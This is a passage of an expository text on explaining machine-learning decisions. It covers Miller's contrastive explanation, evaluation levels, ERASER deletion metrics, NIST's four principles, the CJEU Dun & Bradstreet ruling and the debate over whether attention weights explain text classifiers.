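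Miller cites experimental evidence that people think about causes in terms of alternatives. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two balls colliding, after which one ball went through a gate or missed it, and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed participants looking along the path the ball would have taken. This is evidence about how people judge causes, which is related to the claim about foils but not the same. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of events, and that they ask for contrasts mainly when something surprises them. Questions about a refused loan are usually of the second kind.

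People also want explanations to be selective, and rarely expect to hear every cause of an event. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it didn't choose "beetle". The program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. A full account of the classification would also include eyes, wings and stingers, but the program can leave them out because the foil, "beetle", narrows down which features it needs to mention.

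Probabilities are less helpful than causes. Telling the applicant that borrowers with her score have a 26.8% chance of falling seriously behind is accurate, but in Miller's account a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying without an explanation of the generalisation itself. Lenders can give only part of the causal explanation, because a scorecard shows exactly what caused the decision but not what causes people to default.

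Finally, explanation is social. The explainer chooses what to say based on what the other person already believes, and the other person can ask follow-up questions. The user in Miller's example also asks how the program learned that spiders have eight legs, and why it didn't label the picture as an octopus. The answer to the second question is that the program only classifies arthropods, which more detail about legs would not have revealed. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues add that explaining too much can confuse people, because someone who is told what they already understand may start to doubt that they understood it.

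Based on these findings, Miller separates causal attribution from explanation. Extracting and displaying the causes of a decision is attribution, and it leaves the user to work out the explanation. Doran and colleagues made much the same complaint about interpretable systems. On Miller's view, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would only be attribution.

Miller's advice conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's on one point. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better if the aim is to win a user's trust. He recognises that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the listener, who wants to understand. Such an explanation would serve a refused applicant badly, because she may spend a year fixing something that made no difference. A lender can be selective without giving a less likely explanation, by choosing one or two causes that suit her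 question from those that affected the decision.

Miller's evidence comes mainly from people explaining things to other people, so it doesn't prove that people want the same kind of explanation from software. He relies partly on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect human-like explanations from them. That argument is reasonable, but researchers still need to test it on actual explanations.

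### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers often judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely the test resembles real use. The loan examples in the table are ours.

| Level | Who takes part | Loan example |
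|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task, or a shortened version of it | Refused applicants use their letters to find errors in their credit files |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people doing a simpler task | Volunteers read the lender's reasons and predict its decision on an invented applicant |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the factors in each explanation and prefers the shorter one |

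Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful, because they measure whether it serves its purpose. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the best test is to have doctors diagnose patients with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by people, since a program's explanation might be better than none but worse than a colleague's. Such experiments take a lot of time, and language researchers rarely run them, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

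Human-grounded evaluation can use several tasks. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. A forced choice largely measures plausibility, whereas the simulation tasks measure whether people have learned something about the model. Mueller and colleagues also recommend having people predict an AI system's outputs, then interviewing them about how they think it works.

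A forward simulation test is more informative when participants see the explanation for one applicant and then predict the decision for another. If they predict the decision for the same applicant, an explanation such as "refused because of a past late payment" gives them the answer, so they can be right without learning anything about how the lender decides.

Functionally grounded tests are cheap, but they depend on work at the other levels. Preferring an explanation with three factors to one with ten makes sense only if someone has shown that people understand shorter explanations better. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which measurements are good substitutes for which real uses. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses the same label for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model, so a "functionally grounded" result may be about simplicity or faithfulness.

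Researchers still assess these qualities separately. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) evaluates explanations for faithfulness, plausibility and utility, where utility means helping a user achieve a goal. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another, so a good result in a user study can't replace a test of faithfulness.

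### Deleting the highlighted words

The most common tests of faithfulness for highlighted text follow a simple idea. If the highlighted words really mattered, the model should become less confident without them, and it should stay about as confident if it sees nothing else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two scores as part of a benchmark of seven language datasets:

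comprehensiveness = confidence on the whole text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the whole text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

In both cases, "confidence" is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is negative. Its confidence falls to 0.30 when a researcher removes the highlighted words, and to 0.85 when the researcher keeps only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because a faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that removing the words that supposedly support the answer made the model more confident in it.

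One score isn't enough because a text can give the same evidence twice. Suppose the review calls the film both "awful" and "terrible", and the heatmap highlights only "awful". Without that word, confidence might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, since "terrible" is still there. Comprehensiveness would be 0.02, a poor score, because "awful" wasn't necessary for the decision. With "awful" alone, confidence might be 0.87. Sufficiency would then be 0.03, a good score, because the word was enough for the decision.

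Many methods give every word a number but set no cutoff for which words count as highlighted. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also compare each method with a random ranking, without which the scores are hard to interpret. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for the random ranking, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the text. LIME's score is about three times the random score, though well below the 0.60 in our example.

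The benchmark also shows that a more plausible explanation is not always more faithful. People had marked the words they thought supported each answer. On a set of commonsense questions, LIME's ranking of words agreed with these marks slightly less well than a random ranking did (0.544 against 0.594, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the words LIME ranked highly reduced the model's confidence about three times as much as removing random ones (0.223 against 0.072). A researcher who checked only whether the highlights looked sensible would have rejected the more faithful method.

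However, Sun found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the text supplied with a question. Faithfulness tests measure one kind of dependence between words and output, which may not be the kind a user cares about.

### Why deletion can give the wrong answer

Deleting words has a more basic problem, which Bastings and Filippova raised about leave-one-out. The model's confidence may drop only because a text with gaps is unlike its training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

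Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) explain in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* why replacing words with a blank doesn't solve this, even for models that learned to fill in blanks. Training usually blanks out only 12% or 15% of the words, while a deletion test blanks out up to 100%. The model may also lose its ability to handle blanks when engineers later adapt it to a task such as sorting reviews. Comparing the result with random deletion helps a little, since both texts contain blanks, but one text may still be less like the training text than the other.

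One remedy is to delete the supposedly important words from the training data as well and train a new model. The new model has been trained on text with gaps, but training it takes a lot of computation, and the pattern of gaps can reveal the right answer. The test also evaluates the new model rather than the one people use, and a network trained without the word "awful" will learn to rely on "terrible" instead.

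Madsen, Reddy and Chandar prefer to prepare the original model for the test. While adapting it to its task, they leave half of each batch of training examples intact and blank out a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They then use a statistical test to check whether texts with blanks still look unusual to the model. Next, they blank out the words rated most important step by step, recalculating the importance scores each time, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when words are blanked out at random. They applied the method to 16 datasets and nine ways of measuring importance. Measures that work by blanking out words were generally more faithful than gradients, and they became more faithful than before because the model could now handle blanks.

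The drawback is that developers have to train the model this way, so an outside auditor can't apply the method to a finished network that a bank has bought. A statistical test that finds nothing odd about an input also doesn't prove that the input is ordinary.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the AI developer Guide Labs, build this lesson into the definition of faithfulness. They start by specifying which changes to the model or its input they want to make, such as blanking out a word, and how large an error they will tolerate. An explanation is then faithful if it meets two conditions:

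1. **Agreement.** The importance scores predict the effect of those changes to within the tolerance.
2. **Validity.** The model's training covered changes of that kind.

Suppose an explanation implies that blanking out the late payment will lower a network's raw score for "refuse" by 2.0, and the score falls by 1.9. The error is 0.1, so with a tolerance of 0.2 the explanation satisfies agreement. But if the network was never trained on applications with blanks, the explanation fails validity, because the drop may be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. A comprehensiveness score of 0.60 from an ordinary film-review program fails validity for the same reason. Guide Labs trained its language model Steerling-8B on text with blanks so that this kind of test would be valid.

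This definition is more precise than "reflects the model's reasoning", and it provides the sliding scale Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, because a researcher can vary the tolerance and the set of changes. The Guide Labs paper defines a word's importance as the change in the output when that word alone is blanked out, so the scores are guaranteed to match the effect of blanking out any single word. They are only tested when they have to predict the effect of blanking out several words at once. For example, blanking out either "awful" or "terrible" alone might barely change the output, while blanking out both reverses the decision. Adding up their two scores would predict almost no change, so the explanation would fail.

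Even a valid test may address the wrong question. A blank in the late-payment field means that the lender doesn't know whether the applicant has ever paid late, but the applicant wants to know what would have happened if she never had. To find out, a researcher has to change the entry to "none" instead of removing it, and the two changes may have quite different effects.

### What official bodies require

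Government bodies have arrived at similar distinctions from the other direction, by asking what users and citizens need. For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should follow four principles:

- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands them.
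- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is deliberately undemanding, so even a false or unintelligible explanation satisfies it. The next two principles require explanations to be meaningful and accurate. Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues separate it from the accuracy of the decision. A system can misreport its reasons for a correct decision or correctly report its reasons for a wrong one. A meaningful explanation need not be plausible. A reader can understand it perfectly and still find it unconvincing, which may be what she needs in order to object.

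Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and meaning compete, as they do for Doran and colleagues' doctor, so they allow for different levels of detail when measuring accuracy. The principle of knowledge limits covers a different danger. A bird-identification program given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird, and a fluent explanation for calling the apple a robin would make matters worse.

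European law goes further because it gives individuals an enforceable right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose because a company gave a customer almost no information in response to such a request.

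The customer, whom the court calls CK, was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after failing a credit check, even though her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, gave her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The city of Vienna nevertheless declined to enforce the ruling because it held that the agency had already met its obligations.

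The answer that age, address and sex each count for a third may have described the formula accurately, but it doesn't tell CK which of them counted against her, or by how much. Without knowing that, she can't spot a wrong address or argue that the agency drew the wrong conclusion from a correct one.

When CK went back to court, a court-appointed expert listed what the agency should disclose, including the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her verify this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This was effectively a test of faithfulness, because CK could apply the formula to other cases and check whether it produced the scores the agency had actually given.

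The Austrian judges referred the case to the CJEU, which held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Because of the word "actually", a plausible story about how such scores usually work is not enough. According to the legal website datenrecht.ch, neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is acceptable. The court suggested showing how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of contrast that Miller's research would support.

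The ruling also limits companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. An Austrian rule normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit this.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act sets out a related right for people affected by decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human was involved in making it. Explaining the system's role takes more than an analysis of the network, which wouldn't reveal whether a loan officer merely glanced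 at an applicant's score or had no power to depart from it.

### Four criteria

None of these sources offers a complete test, but together they support four criteria for an explanation of a particular decision.

1. **It is faithful.** The explanation describes what the system relied on, and somebody has tested this on the system itself. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the result should state which changes the researchers tried and how large the errors were.
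2. **It gives a reason and not only a location.** A dark patch over "late payments" on an application form shows where something important was. A reason also states what the system found there and which way it counted. US credit rules, which accept "length of residence" as a reason, require little more than a location.
3. **It uses terms its reader knows.** The same explanation can pass for an analyst and fail for an applicant, so a claim that a system is explainable should specify to whom.
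4. **It helps the reader predict or contest decisions.** After reading it, she should be better at working out what the system would do in another case, or able to point to an error in her own.

An explanation can meet some of the criteria and fail others. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" may have been faithful, and it used ordinary words, but it gave CK no reason and nothing to contest. A refusal letter that cites an invented late payment gives a clear reason in familiar terms. It also seems to satisfy the fourth criterion, until the applicant acts on it and the bank refuses her again. An unfaithful explanation can therefore fail criteria it seemed to meet, and unfaithfulness is the failure readers are least able to detect.

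NIST's principle of knowledge limits isn't on the list because it concerns whether a system should answer at all. Completeness has no entry of its own either, because an applicant needs only enough to deal with the cases she cares about, not a description that covers every possible borrower. For the 35-year-old, two sentences would be enough: "We refused your application because you scored 16 points and our limit is nine. Nine of your points were for a debt you paid more than a month late, and without them you would have scored seven and we would have accepted you."

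## Do attention weights show what a text classifier relied on?

In 2019, three pairs of researchers used similar networks to test whether the words with the highest attention weights produce a text classifier's decision. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention is not explanation. Working independently, Serrano and Smith found in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter then argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that part of Jain and Wallace's evidence did not support their conclusion.

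Most of the networks had a recurrent encoder, which reads a text one token at a time and passes information from each token to the next. Jain and Wallace's main encoder, a BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so the hidden state for a word can carry information from anywhere in the text. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

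### Do attention and gradients agree?

To test whether attention weights agree with gradients, Jain and Wallace trained networks to sort film reviews, tweets, news stories and hospital records, to answer questions about short texts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings score about 0, and reversed rankings score −1.

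In the three-word review "awful slow film", for example, attention ranks the words in the order they appear, but leave-one-out ranks "film" above "slow". The rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

The table gives the average τ for four of the datasets. Where there are two figures, they are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
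|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Hospital records (type of anemia) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The averaging encoder processes each word without information from its neighbours. Its attention weights matched the gradients better than the recurrent encoder's on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. This suggests that the recurrent encoder's weights matched less well because it mixes information from different words.

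The averaging encoder also helps Jain and Wallace answer an objection to τ. A long review contains many unimportant words, which any method will rank more or less at random, and this lowers τ. But τ still reached 0.65 for the averaging networks, which classified the same reviews. On almost every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out also agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

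Jain and Wallace conceded that τ might hide good agreement about the few most important words. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found some evidence of this in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, using Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and so depends more on the words with the largest ones. In an ordinary recurrent network, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDb, 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases. The τ of 0.37 probably understates the agreement for film reviews, but agreement varies a great deal between tasks.

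### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next took trained networks and changed only the attention weights, leaving the hidden states and the final layer as they were. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even when a single word had held most of the weight. For the hostile film review in which "waste" stood out, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

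Random shuffling might miss the most extreme cases, so the researchers also used an optimisation program to search for them. For each text, it looked for "adversarial weights", which differed as much as possible from the original weights but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The researchers measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum.

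In the hostile review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network still scored the review at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second map might conclude that "was" had produced the low score. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so the reader cannot learn from either map why the network gave that score.

The results were different for one dataset of hospital records. When a network had detected diabetes in a patient's record, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction considerably, and very different weights that preserved the prediction were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the network's output drops when those words lose their weight. They treat this as an exception, but it suggests that attention maps may be more reliable when the evidence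 lies in a handful of words.

### Why the weights can change so much

Attention computes a weighted average, so its result lies between the smallest and largest values it averages. If those values are close together, the weights make little difference to the result.

Suppose three hidden states contribute 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 to the verdict on a film, and their attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weighted sum is 0.871, and swapping the first and last weights lowers it to 0.842. The table compares this example with the review "awful slow film" and gives the probability that each review is positive.

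| | Similar hidden states (0.90, 0.80, 0.85) | Different hidden states (−2, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Sum 0.871, probability 0.705 | Sum −1.49, probability 0.18 |
| Reversed weights | Sum 0.842, probability 0.699 | Sum 0.24, probability 0.56 |

Reversing the attention weights moves the darkest shading on the map from the first word to the last. This changes the output by only 0.006 when the hidden states are similar, which is within Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01, but it changes the verdict from negative to positive when the hidden states are different.

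Mohankumar and colleagues found that recurrent encoders tend to produce similar hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, within a text. They compared the direction of each hidden state with the average for its text, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The mean was 0.69 on IMDb, compared with 0.08 for lists pointing in random directions, and it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across all their datasets.

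They then changed the training to penalise similar hidden states. On IMDb, this cut the figure from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs much more. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and saw the effect change. The attention maps also became more sensible. Punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, and its share of the attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

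Developers can therefore make attention weights matter more, but only by training the network for it, which may reduce accuracy. On questions about CNN articles, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2%. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) propose another change to training, a word-level objective, and report that it makes attention in recurrent networks a more credible explanation.

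Even when attention weights affect the output, an attention map can mislead. It colours individual words, but each weight belongs to a hidden state that can mix information from several words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, an article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a hidden state for "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". If this hidden state gets a high weight, the map will highlight "movie", although "good" may have made the difference.

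This also complicates the case of "waste" and "was". The encoder may have carried information about "waste" into the hidden state for "was". The two sets of weights could then draw on the same evidence, in which case Jain and Wallace would be wrong to treat them as incompatible accounts of what the network used. The second map would still mislead readers, because they wouldn't think of "waste" when they saw "was" highlighted.

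### Removing the heaviest weights

Serrano and Smith gave attention an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the final layer, not whether those hidden states correspond to words. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each task had five or ten possible labels.

Serrano and Smith began by setting the highest weight in a text to zero, scaling up the others so that they still added up to 1, and checking whether the network's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, which is some evidence that attention reflects what the network relied on. But in the networks that applied attention to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in about 84% to 90% of texts, depending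 on the dataset. They found this surprising because these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

Part of the reason may be repetition. If several sentences of a question show that it is about sport, the network can do without any one of them. To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with an order based on gradients, which here measure how fast the output changes when an attention weight changes.

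Changing the decision usually took fewer removals in attention order than in random order, but more than in gradient order. For ten of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks that weighted individual words, changing the decision often required removing a large fraction of the text's hidden states, far more than the few dark words a reader would notice on an attention map.

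This argument holds even if gradients are an imperfect measure of importance. If removing hidden states in any other order changes the decision after fewer removals, the attention order did not find the smallest set of hidden states that the decision depends on. The test defines importance narrowly, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge, because it counts only changes in the network's top answer. A sentence that made the network much less confident in a five-star rating would not count unless the rating changed.

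The type of encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed sooner in word-level networks whose encoders mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still in networks with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally matched or outperformed the gradients. Jain and Wallace's earlier results with averaging networks, obtained by a different method, support the same conclusion.

### The reply

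Wiegreffe and Pinter first published part of their argument as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the discussion that followed. Wiegreffe and Pinter call Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but they object to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights.

A trained network calculates its attention weights from its hidden states, using parameters learned along with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this calculation and substituted weights that the network might never have produced. They also ran a separate search for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one number, the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter considered the search's success unsurprising.

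How much this objection matters depends on the question. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and held everything else fixed, which is a reasonable way to test whether a network's output depends on those weights. But their experiment can't show whether training leads a network to put its weight on informative words, because it replaces the weights the network learned to assign. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests better suited to that question.

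Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the networks with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On AG News, a set of news stories, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) On 20 Newsgroups, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. The gap was larger on the diabetes records, where the scores were 0.706 and 0.775. They dropped the two news datasets from their later tests because, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

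Leaving out 20 Newsgroups would remove Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations with gradients, but not the weak ones on IMDb and the hospital records. The equal-weights test shows that a network can learn to manage without attention, but not that a network trained with attention makes no use of it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both cases in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On IMDb, a network trained with equal weights from the start lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, while one trained with ordinary attention lost 6.3 points when they imposed equal weights on it afterwards.

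Vashishth and colleagues also doubt that findings about single texts apply to other tasks. When a network had to compare two texts, for example to judge whether one sentence follows from another, training it with equal attention weights lowered the score by 27 to 50 points. They argue that attention in a single-text classifier is only a gate that controls how much of each hidden state passes through. In a comparison task, the weights on one text also depend on the other text. Even so, a network may need attention without producing a faithful map. On questions about CNN articles, which also involve comparing two texts, equal weights lowered the score by 30.8 points, but Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only 0.20 between attention and gradients on the same dataset.

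Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each network, differing only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary for that reason alone. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the copies produced similar weights. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these records less surprising. This variation is a problem for anyone reading an attention map, since the map may depend on an arbitrary starting value. It doesn't prove the maps wrong, though, because copies with different starting values may really rely on different words.

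If learned attention weights pick out informative words, they should be useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and gave it weights from different sources. The table shows its F1 scores with each source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
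| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the network's weights, slightly above the network's own 0.902. Adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. They did well only on the anemia records, where Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that they were also closer to the original weights.

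This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. It shows that the weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. It does not show that the recurrent network relied on those words, because a network could put its highest weights on informative words and still reach its decisions mostly through information that its encoder had spread over the rest of the text.

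**Adversaries for a whole dataset.** The adversarial weights in the table came from a stricter method than Jain and Wallace's. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, they added up two terms:

loss = difference between the outputs − λ × difference between the attention weights

Training minimizes the loss, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention weights differ from the first network's. The second network had to use the same parameters for every review, so it couldn't be adjusted separately for each one.

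The results varied by dataset. On IMDb, the second network's weights differed from the first's by 0.615 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69, yet its F1 score was 0.905. On the diabetes records, a similar difference of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the text-by-text search made the weights seem considerably easier to change than they are, but they also say that most of their results support the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate.

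The IMDb result is more favourable to Jain and Wallace than the title *Attention is not not Explanation* suggests. A second full network classified film reviews as well as the original did, with almost entirely different attention weights. The same weights lowered the simple model's score to 0.700, so the second network must have got its information some other way, presumably through its encoder. But this experiment can't show that the original network's attention map was wrong, because the second network had its own encoder and may have reached the same classifications from different words.

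### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that Jain and Wallace hold attention to too high a standard. In their view, researchers use it to provide one possible explanation, not the only one, so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first one false. This argument has some merit. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", a map that highlights either word gives a good reason for a negative verdict.

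Jain and Wallace themselves accept that a map might show enough evidence for a decision without showing all of it, and that this may be acceptable for some purposes. But this defence works only if each map highlights real evidence. It can justify one map that highlights "awful" and another that highlights "terrible", but not a map that highlights "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter think the answer depends on what people mean by an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other weights could give the same prediction, and researchers should ask people whether the attention maps make sense. If it has to show how the network gets from inputs to outputs, they agree that very different weights for the same prediction count against attention. For this second kind of explanation, they find Jain and Wallace's general approach valuable but object to how it was carried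 out.

Only the second reading would help someone who wants to challenge a decision. An attention map can hide what a network relies on. Bastings and Filippova describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to put little attention on a set of forbidden words while still relying on them. A lender could use the same technique so that the map shows little attention on an applicant's postcode even though the network relies on it.

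### Why not use saliency methods?

*Attention is not Explanation* cites an earlier case study, *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018), of a network that classifies how two sentences are related. The network made three different, correct decisions, but its attention maps for them looked much the same. The maps showed which words the network had matched across the sentences, but not how the matches affected its decision, so the researchers turned to saliency as an alternative.

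Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that saliency methods are generally better than attention weights for explaining predictions. In most papers on attention as explanation, they observed, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this and typically take account of the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the encoder has combined information from different words. Researchers were already testing attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova asked why they didn't use the gradients instead. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since a developer can calculate a gradient with one extra line of code.

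Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion by deriving formulas for several kinds of explanation in a network with a single attention layer. In each part of that network, a token's contribution to the output is its attention weight multiplied by a second number, which depends on how the final layer uses the token's representation. An attention map shows only the weight, so two words that look equally important on the map can push the output in opposite directions, or one of them may not affect it at all. In one review, "popular" was the most important word according to attention, but not according to any other method they tried.

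The network is much simpler than the ones people use, but the attention maps of larger networks leave out the same number. Multiplying the attention weights by that number would correct the map of a one-layer network in which each representation stands for a single word, but it would not undo the mixing of information between words in a recurrent encoder.

The case against attention is stronger than the case for any particular saliency method. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) again used Kendall's τ to compare five saliency methods with each other and with attention. In a recurrent network on IMDb, the five methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.56 to 0.94) but much less with attention (0.20 to 0.25). This supports Jain and Wallace in the setting they studied. But the methods agreed less on pairs of sentences, and in a newer type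 of network most of them hardly agreed at all.

Neely and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. A low correlation shows that two methods differ, but not which is wrong, and there may be no single correct ranking. They also give an example in which maps that highlight roughly the same words have an average τ of only 0.01. Their objection weakens Jain and Wallace's first experiment, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. It affects Serrano and Smith's removal experiments less, because Serrano and Smith tested each ranking on the network itself.

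Saliency methods can disagree because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same units and compare the input with the same baseline before treating their disagreement as real. For example, both methods could be right if one compares a review with an empty text and the other measures the effect of removing a single word.

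Some saliency maps have failed a more basic test. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes how Adebayo and colleagues trained an image classifier on randomly chosen labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many saliency methods still produced maps that looked much like those of a properly trained network. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method, and they accept that attention may be useful for other purposes. They cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster with attention trained for that purpose than with random or ordinary attention.

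### What each side established

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since neither claims that attention weights are always faithful or that they never are. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks, and they say this should caution anyone looking to an attention map for the one faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent encoders and reported that attention behaved better with simple encoders.

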